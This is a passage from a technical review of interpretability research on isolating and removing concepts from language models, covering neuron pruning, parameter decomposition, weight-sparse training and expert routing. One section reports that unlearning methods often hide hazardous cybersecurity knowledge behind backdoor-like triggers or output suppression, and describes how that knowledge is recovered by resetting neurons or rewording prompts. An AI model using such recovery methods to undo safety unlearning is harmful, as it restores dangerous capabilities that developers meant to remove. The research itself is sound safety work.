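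### How many neurons a prediction needs

The most detailed criticism concerns the pruning result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary (dense) models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

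For isolation, the share of neurons each token uses may matter more than the number. The number matters to someone who wants to explain a prediction by reading every neuron behind it. If two tokens used neurons picked at random, the expected overlap between their sets would equal the share, so overlap in Gemma 3 would fall from 38% to about 22%. Related tokens presumably overlap by more than chance, and even a 22% overlap would be far from separate regions.

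The critics also note that Tigges and colleagues did not prune the *shared expert*, a group of neurons active on every token. When the critics included it, the Goodfire team's rule kept about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same loss. The shared expert is an obvious place to look for neurons that every concept needs, so leaving it out makes the network look more separable than it is.

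Routing might also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in an expert responded strongly to only a few distinct tokens. When the critics grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. The critics have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

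In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a separate objection, that any such result depends on the texts used, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for removing concepts, because anyone trying to recover a dangerous one is likely to use unusual prompts. Goodfire has not replied under either post. The first group of critics plans to test the 90% estimate next.

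### What the "John" neuron writes

Most earlier work described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. To compute it, one slightly changes the residual stream at some layer, measures the resulting change at the final layer, and averages this effect over many prompts to get a matrix J (Elie, *J-space, open models*). If U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, then UJw estimates how much a neuron with output vector w raises or lowers each token's score.

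The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by these inputs, but it raises the score of the same token, "John", in both cases. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not include the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, as in the second row of the table above, so it adds −w, and a researcher who interpreted w itself would infer the opposite effect.

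In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure covers only concepts written at the same time, so the John neuron counts as writing one concept, although it serves two unrelated facts. Its function is readable, but neither hacking tools nor the New Testament has a neuron of its own. If a developer switched off the John neuron to delete knowledge of hacking tools while keeping the New Testament, this would weaken the right answer to both questions and leave most of what the model knows about password cracking untouched.

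They also found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning in most layers. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it usually still promoted the same words. One set of directions can therefore identify neurons concerned with a concept throughout the model, which makes a region easier to compile. But because neurons in many layers can promote the same word, removing those in one layer may have little effect.

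### Facts that depend on dozens of neurons

Single facts usually depend on many neurons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the Anthropic work, reports that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as more neurons were missing. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

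In one test, researchers intervened on the neurons that help the model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that had never learned who wrote the book, but knew everything else, might well guess the same. The answer is therefore consistent with the intervention removing only that fact, but confirming this would require asking about García Márquez's other books and about other Latin American novels.

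The damage could grow with the number of facts removed, as a rough calculation shows. The model has about 460,000 MLP neurons. If each fact depended on 100 of them, scattered at random, two facts would share only 0.02 neurons on average. But removing 1,000 facts would switch off about 20% of all the neurons, including about 20 of the 100 that each remaining fact depends on. In a real model, a fact's neurons are not scattered at random, because they represent concepts related to the fact. Two facts about Latin American novelists therefore probably share many more than 0.02 neurons, and two facts about unrelated subjects fewer.

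In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons instead of single ones. For ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had the most influence on the next token. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to find closely linked groups. On new prompts, they tested whether a group was necessary by ablating it, and whether it was sufficient by ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

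One group of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed most predictions substantially. Without them, for example, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, left the predictions nearly the same. Removing any one of the six did almost no harm, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

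The group passed all the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". That percentage is weaker evidence of isolation than it looks, because it does not measure how much removing the six neurons damages other predictions. A prompt passes only if the group is both necessary and sufficient, so a prompt would not be counted if removing the group damaged its prediction but the model also needed other neurons to make it.

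Some groups of neurons suppress a word. Ablating two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 0.21 to 0.74. Deleting all the neurons connected with a concept could therefore make the model mention it more often. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) found a similar pattern in the weights of 12 models. Many neurons in the early to middle layers strengthen a direction they detect, while later layers contain more neurons that weaken it.

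Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues note that the other prompts may depend on computations that no small group carries out, or on groups that their search missed. Their examples concern grammar, formatting, copying, arithmetic and particular words, which are much smaller targets than a body of knowledge someone might want to remove, such as virology.

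### Knowledge that unlearning leaves in place

Studying neurons can also show what happened to a concept after someone tried to remove it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in the WMDP benchmark. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

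According to 凤凰网, some of these models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when choosing among options A, B, C and D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Bair and colleagues had suspected a similar problem when ablating a single attention head reduced scores on the same benchmark to chance.

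Judging from the neurons, the models seemed to hide answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation, much as a trigger does in a model with a planted backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) blocked the answer near the output. The right answer seemed to emerge about halfway through the layers before later layers suppressed it. Training had amplified some neurons that were already active on all text, by 3 to 50 times with most of these methods and by hundreds of times with TAR.

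When the researchers reset a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons in several of the models to their state before unlearning, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. The small region that unlearning had changed controlled access to those answers, while the knowledge remained elsewhere in the network. A developer who saw a change confined to a few neurons and a collapsed test score could easily conclude that those neurons had contained the concept.

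The nine models outside the group of 14 may not have lost their knowledge either. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A model can therefore fail the stricter test because something disrupts its answers, even though it still contains much of what it was supposed to forget.

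Tests that do not look inside the network support this conclusion. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models which passed standard tests of forgetting could still be made to recall the information when researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly lost facts, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept them.

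## Splitting trained weights into simpler components

A network's architecture divides it into neurons, heads and single weights, but after training any of these may serve several purposes at once, as the "John" neuron does. *Parameter decomposition* instead writes the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, called components, each of which can spread over many neurons or heads. To remove a concept, one subtracts its components from the weights instead of setting chosen weights to zero.

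*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three aims for splitting a network's weights into a sum of components. The components should add up to the original weights, since otherwise they might describe a different network that gives the same answers. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Each should also be simple, or the whole network could count as a single component. For a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues contend that one direction in the space of all weights holds this fact, even if that direction spans many neurons and layers. Deleting the weights along that direction should change nothing on inputs that do not use the fact, as isolation requires.

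### Two mechanisms in the same four weights

The simplest components are rank-one matrices, like the changes that ROME makes. Each is a column vector times a row vector. The row vector determines what the component reads from its input, and the column vector determines what it writes.

Suppose that chess text reaches a layer as the input (1, 1) and recipes reach it as (1, −1). The layer's weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). It is the sum of two rank-one matrices:

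- A, with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), is the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 1).
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (3, −3), is the column (1, 3) times the row (1, −1).

A turns the chess input into (4, 2) and the recipe input into zero. B turns the recipe input into (2, 6) and the chess input into zero.

| Change to W | Output for chess | Output for recipes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | (2, 6) |
| Set the top left entry to zero | (1, 2) | (−1, 6) |
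| Set the top row to zero | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| Subtract A | (0, 0) | (2, 6) |

Both mechanisms use all four entries, so their overlap is 100%, yet subtracting A removes chess and leaves recipes unchanged. Ablating entries cannot reveal this, because each of the 15 ways to set one or more of the four entries to zero changes both outputs. Removing chess completely this way requires setting all four entries to zero, which deletes the whole matrix.

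W can also be split in other ways, such as into its left and right columns, but then each input needs both parts. A and B therefore serve the second aim better, but only because of the inputs the layer receives. As with edited facts, the separation fails once there are more concepts than dimensions. If the input for a third concept were (1, 0), subtracting A would change its output from (3, 4) to (1, 3).

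### From attributions to random masks

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), starts with candidate components and gradually improves them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Two further terms in the loss keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and push each component towards low rank.

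*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a typical input uses. And gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

Their replacement, SPD, uses only rank-one components that each lie in a single matrix. A mechanism may need several of them, so they have to be grouped afterwards. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Instead of using gradients, SPD trains small networks to predict the *causal importance* of each component for the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between its g and 1 and penalises any change in the network's output. A second penalty pushes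 every g towards zero. A component can therefore have a low g only if the network works without it, however much of it and of the other unneeded components is removed. For the chess input above, g should be 1 for A and 0 for B, because the output stays at (4, 2) whatever fraction of B remains.

### Tests with known answers

The pentagon network is a useful test because its correct decomposition is known. It has five features and two hidden units, and each column of its weight matrix serves one input feature, so there should be five rank-one components. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot find them, because they give at most two components for this matrix. The table shows how well the components matched the true columns in direction (cosine similarity) and length (ratio) for the pentagon and a larger network, with 1 being a perfect score on both measures.

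| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 units | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 units | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's components pointed in the right directions but were too short, so subtracting a component from the pentagon network would leave about a tenth of the feature's weights behind.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an extra matrix in the middle of the network that passes the two hidden values through unchanged. SPD again found five components for the first matrix, but only two for the new one, and almost every input needs both. The features share the new matrix, and no part of it belongs to a single feature, so removing a feature from this network requires changing the first matrix. APD failed to find this structure.

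Researchers also tried both methods on the network with 50 neurons that was meant to compute 100 functions. Each method found about one component per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons, even though the functions share neurons. Braun and colleagues tested APD's components by deleting half of them at a time. The error rose only slightly if the components for the active inputs were kept, but sharply if they were among those deleted. There were exceptions because some components also held part of a second function.

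The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output onwards. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found a single block that every input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a badly chosen k, though they admit they had not known which result to expect. Later work also traced this network's apparent advantage to an unintended connection, so the network is weaker evidence than the pentagon.

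### The objective for a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a whole language model. They found that SPD's training with random masks was no longer enough, because an optimiser could find supposedly unneeded components whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), trains against removals chosen this way.

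VPD multiplies each component by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the component always stays at full strength. If g is 0, r can set it to any strength. The loss has five terms:

0.5·R + 0.5·A + 0.0002·M + 0.0001·F + 10⁷·D

- R is the difference between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the masked model when every r is random. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities.
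- A is the same difference when an optimiser chooses the values of r to make it as large as possible.
- M adds up gᵖ over all components and averages the total over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings M closer to a plain count of the components in use.
- F penalises components that many tokens need. If S is the sum of a component's gᵖ over a batch, its penalty is S·log₂(1 + S), divided by the number of tokens.
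- D is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. VPD puts this difference in a remainder matrix and treats it as unneeded for every input.

The loss includes F because a rank-one component can do two unrelated jobs, and M does not reward separating them. Before the division, a component needed for 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,484. Two components each needed for 250 tokens have a combined penalty of about 3,986, so splitting the component lowers the loss.

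A separate transformer predicts g. It takes the activations entering every decomposed matrix and produces one value per component for each token. Based on its reported dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete resistance to the optimiser, because in a model with superposition, unused mechanisms add small errors that mostly cancel, and an optimiser could remove just the negative ones. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser use one set of r values for a whole batch of texts. They justify this with the example of someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology. That person would subtract only the components needed for biology, then use the edited model on all kinds of text. The components chosen would be very unlikely to match the accidental errors on any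 particular input. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try this erasure, though it is the experiment that would show most directly whether VPD can isolate a body of knowledge.

### How much of the model survives

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. The average token needed 205, or about 2% of those in use. The table shows the loss with different components switched on and the remainder matrix left out. The last column shows what share of the original training the model took to reach the same loss.

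| Components switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the needed components raises the loss by 8.5%. The neuron counts in the previous section are based on an allowed increase of 2.9%, so the 2% figure is not directly comparable with them.

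In a harsher test, the optimiser searched for harmful combinations of components to remove. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Removing some sets of supposedly unneeded components together therefore wrecks the output. A developer who deletes many concepts would not choose the worst set on purpose, but would still be removing a large combination that nobody had checked.

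In the second layer, every component of the matrices that determine where attention heads attend has weights in several heads. One pair of components directs attention to the previous few tokens, and removing its contribution eliminated this behaviour in every head that showed it clearly. A search over whole heads, like that of Bair and colleagues, would have split this mechanism into several parts.

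### Removing and rewriting components

The web edition of the same paper follows individual predictions through the components. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Removing one component in the last attention layer makes "his" the most likely next word. Another component on the same path responds to female names but also, apparently, to scientific text, so deleting it to remove gender might also damage how the model handles science.

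The team also searched for all the components behind this prediction. Without an adversarial optimiser, the search found six. With only these on, "her" had a probability of 0.895, higher than in the intact model. But when an optimiser chose which of the other components to leave on, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the word, but they do not suppress the computations that favour other words. When the search included the optimiser, it found 150 components. For "The prince lost" it found 160, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions, so these two closely related predictions share most of their components. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much earlier work on circuits has underestimated the number of parts in the same way.

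A second case looks more like selective removal. Given a short prompt with an open angle bracket, the model assigned the matching closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two components lowered this to 0.046, and the model shifted towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. It seemed to retain the information that something was open, but not what. The team tested this on a single prompt and did not report how the removal affected other text.

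Bushnaq and colleagues tried manually editing one component, which responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and helps predict the rest. They replaced its column so that it strongly promotes the letter "o", which turns every emoticon into a surprised face. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that several components seemed to deal only with them.

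### Different runs, different components

If the components are the network's real mechanisms, repeating the decomposition should find them again. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and matched each component to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained components. Similarity was higher for the directions that components read (0.52) and write (0.48). Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP blocks, reached 0.81 with their usual training.

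The team replies that a network may have many decompositions that describe its computation equally well, and that an accurate description matters more than agreement between runs. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand a network. But someone who wants to delete a concept would subtract different weights depending on the random seed, and the paper does not test whether the results would be equivalent.

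Another worry is that the number of components depends on how many the researcher allows. Transcoders with more features available tend to split a general feature into ever narrower ones. But when the team varied the number of components available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count used for this test. Their explanation is that surplus narrow components would distort the output whenever a mask left them switched on.

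Merging is harder to rule out. The team saw components that had two unrelated functions, one for strongly positive inputs and one for strongly negative inputs, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. They added the term F to counter this, and warn that setting its coefficient too low produces fewer components with more mixed functions.

The results are sensitive to other settings too. In SPD, a penalty on g that was too weak left several components active for one function, while one that was too strong split the shared output block into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that most of this false splitting disappeared when they kept masks from falling below zero. Even so, they say a new model usually requires adjusting six settings. The coefficient of M is among the most sensitive, and setting it too high makes the decomposition collapse.

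### Larger models

VPD also requires a lot of compute. Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model took 400,000 training steps and a large network to predict g. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on the texts of interest, which might take much less compute but would not find all of the model's components.

Cao and colleagues tested VPD on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a judge model four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. The judge scored 37% for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, so in the two larger models the components had no recognisable theme. Subtracting the components most relevant to a feature was no more selective than subtracting random ones.

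They attribute this partly to VPD's learning signal, which comes from the model's final output and travels back through every later layer. Their method, ASPD, trains components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also pairs each component with one feature of the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder, and switches the component on only when that feature is active. On Qwen-3-8B, the judge scored 57%, and edits aimed at a single feature were 6.7 times as selective as random ones.

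The comparison may understate VPD's performance, since VPD needs careful tuning and its developers applied it to a whole model at once. But adding ASPD's direct signal to VPD raised its score on Qwen only to 24%, so the signal doesn't fully explain the gap. ASPD also drops the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, so part of a concept could remain outside them. Its edits were also far from isolated. When it targeted single features in Qwen-3-8B, the target's activation changed only about a twentieth as much as those of the other features.

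## Training with few connections or learned experts

Parameter decomposition tries to separate a network's concepts after ordinary training has mixed them together. Changing the training might prevent some of the mixing. One way is to remove most of the connections between neurons, or at least those between separate groups of neurons. Another is to let the network learn which group of neurons to use for each token. These methods don't need labels for concepts, so even a concept that nobody chose in advance could end up in its own region.

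### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, so a concept can easily spread over many neurons and entries. A concept has less room to spread when each neuron has only a few connections.

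Each training step begins with a normal update of all the weights. The program then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. The network also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the remaining weights don't have to store common pairs.

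To see whether this separates skills, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's *nodes* are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Its *edges* are the nonzero weights between nodes.

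The search gives every node a switch and applies mean ablation to the nodes that are off. An optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. The target task loss is 0.15, which a model would get if it always gave the right token a probability of 86%.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, since the search had switched off everything else, and necessary, since removing only their nodes severely damaged performance.

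These tests do not show that the 20 circuits are separate, because Gao and colleagues report neither how much the circuits overlap nor how removing one affects the other 19 tasks. Some overlap seems likely because several tasks are closely related. For example, two involve brackets and two involve telling sets from strings. The team released the models and circuits, so other researchers could measure the overlap and the effects of removing a circuit.

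### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position. Attention heads do this by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, then copying a *value* from the tokens that match. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

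The two neurons and the head's two channels (one for matching, one for the value) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Deleting these four components would therefore also cut 32 connections to parts outside the circuit, which this task does not need. Some of the 32 may serve other tasks. Some may do very little, because the training rule is designed to leave every neuron and attention channel with at least four connections, whether or not it needs them. Deleting only the 9 connections would be more precise, but other tasks may depend on those too.

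The circuits for harder tasks have more outside connections. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a model must track how deeply a list is nested. The simplified circuit for this uses 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit for tracking whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven channels with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues add that in complex tasks, concepts often remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

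The team's checks on ordinary code give some evidence about wider damage, though the loss figures don't identify which abilities the model lost. Zeroing the string circuit's query raised the average loss by about 0.00015. Zeroing one later layer's contribution to the entry that tracks nesting depth raised it by 0.004, about 27 times as much.

The tasks are also much narrower than most concepts a developer might want to remove. The string circuit, for example, distinguishes two kinds of quotation mark. A model without it could still represent what a string is and predict when one should end.

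In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the main advantage of sparse weights is the certainty that there are few interactions and no interference weights, the unwanted connections that arise when features share directions. This removes one source of damage between concepts, but two concepts can still share a neuron or an edge because both need it.

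### Does the model use the circuit?

A search that can switch off thousands of nodes may find a combination that does the task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and tested for this. The earlier finding that sparse models have smaller circuits mostly held. On two of three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and on the third only two did.

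Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed function once the rest of the network was off. One of them distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

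In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where the model can also get the answer by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that used only this shortcut. Those circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. A developer who deleted one of these circuits might leave the model's real mechanism in place.

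A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reports similar problems in that work. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter recommends random or adversarial masks instead, like those in SPD and VPD.

These results are weaker evidence against the OpenAI circuits than they may seem, because the two studies tested circuits differently. Drori replaced missing activations with zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than using averages, but suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. The pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes with averages. Gao and colleagues used averages and also checked that each circuit was necessary.

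The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, which is further evidence for the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines the wider problem by training models at five levels of sparsity, with three random starting points for each.

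### Weights with a single describable use

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero and collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to generate up to 100 candidate descriptions of what those passages had in common, such as numbers in the low 200s or verbs of speech.

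The researchers tested each description of a weight by restoring the weight on only part of the text. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies cuts that rise to 0.0001, it recovers 90% of the increase. Restoring it only on the rest of the text leaves a rise of 0.0009, a recovery of 10%. A description passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75% of the increase and restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the tokens, because one that covered all the text would automatically meet the 75% threshold.

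On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights in an OpenAI sparse model reliably passed. In a pair of models with the same architecture, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary open language model, 0.4% passed. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

This comes closer to testing isolation than circuit size does, because it measures how removing a weight affects all other text in the sample. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short description that passed. Removing a whole concept would probably require deleting many weights, including some of these.

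### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal ability. AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, even on chips designed for sparsity.

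Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller, but it also raises the model's loss, making it less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which concepts overlap less when there are more dimensions to hold them. But the team could not keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this remained a challenge in late 2026.

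The OpenAI team therefore tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They left the dense model unchanged and trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention layer and MLP block. The sparse model and bridges are trained so that a run that starts in one model and finishes in the other should make the same predictions as the dense model alone.

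In one test, the dense model read a string that began with a double quotation mark. The researchers calculated the change that would make the sparse model's node for quotation mark type represent a single mark, then sent that change through the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests changed only activations, so they do not show which of the dense model's weights someone would have to delete.

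*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains an existing model to make its attention sparse. GPT-2's circuits before and after this training overlapped by about 40 to 50%. The links between individual tokens in matching heads overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. The extra training therefore reorganises much of the computation, so a region found in the sparse version is an unreliable guide to the original model. A developer who used the sparse version itself would not have this problem.

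### Penalising connections between clusters

A less drastic approach is to divide the neurons into clusters and penalise only the connections between clusters. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) introduced training methods of this kind and found that they made small networks easier to split, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* whether the clusters then take on different tasks.

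The *clusterability* C of a weight matrix is the sum of the squared weights within clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights. If a matrix has four weights of 3 within clusters and four weights of 1 between them, C is 36/40, or 0.9. If C is 1, the clusters do not interact in that matrix. With k equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 1/k.

Ordinary training produced little separation. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best split a clustering algorithm found had a C of 0.6 for two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. The team then arbitrarily assigned neurons to four equal clusters and added a term to the loss that rewards a high C. With this term, a small transformer trained on modular addition reached complete separation in every part and still solved the task.

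In the image classifier, separation also made circuits smaller, and some clusters became associated with particular categories. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another was sufficient for recognising ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Clusters in the ordinary classifier specialised just as much, so this apparent isolation may not be a result of separation.

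The language models showed no benefit either. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not make the right prediction alone, whether or not training had separated the clusters. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, clusters hardly specialised in different kinds of chemistry problems, and the separated model performed worse than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues note that specialisation might exist at a level of detail they did not test.

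Separating the weights into clusters need not make each cluster specialise, because the penalty depends only on the weights' positions and sizes. It is equally low whether one cluster handles chess and another handles recipes, or every cluster handles half of each.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) encourages modules to specialise by making them compete for inputs. In small, controlled experiments, different modules came to handle different classes of data, and accuracy matched that of an ordinary network. The paper does not claim to separate complete circuits that span several layers.

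### Experts for languages

Mixture-of-experts models already use competition of this kind on a large scale, because the router learns during training which experts to choose. If the router sent all Bengali text to one set of experts and all English text to another, removing the first set might remove only the model's ability to process Bengali.

In *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE. For each language in Qwen, they listed the 30 experts the router chose most often across all layers. The lists for languages with a lot of training text, such as English, shared almost no experts with those for languages with little, such as Bengali and Swahili. Languages with little training text tended to share the same small group of experts.

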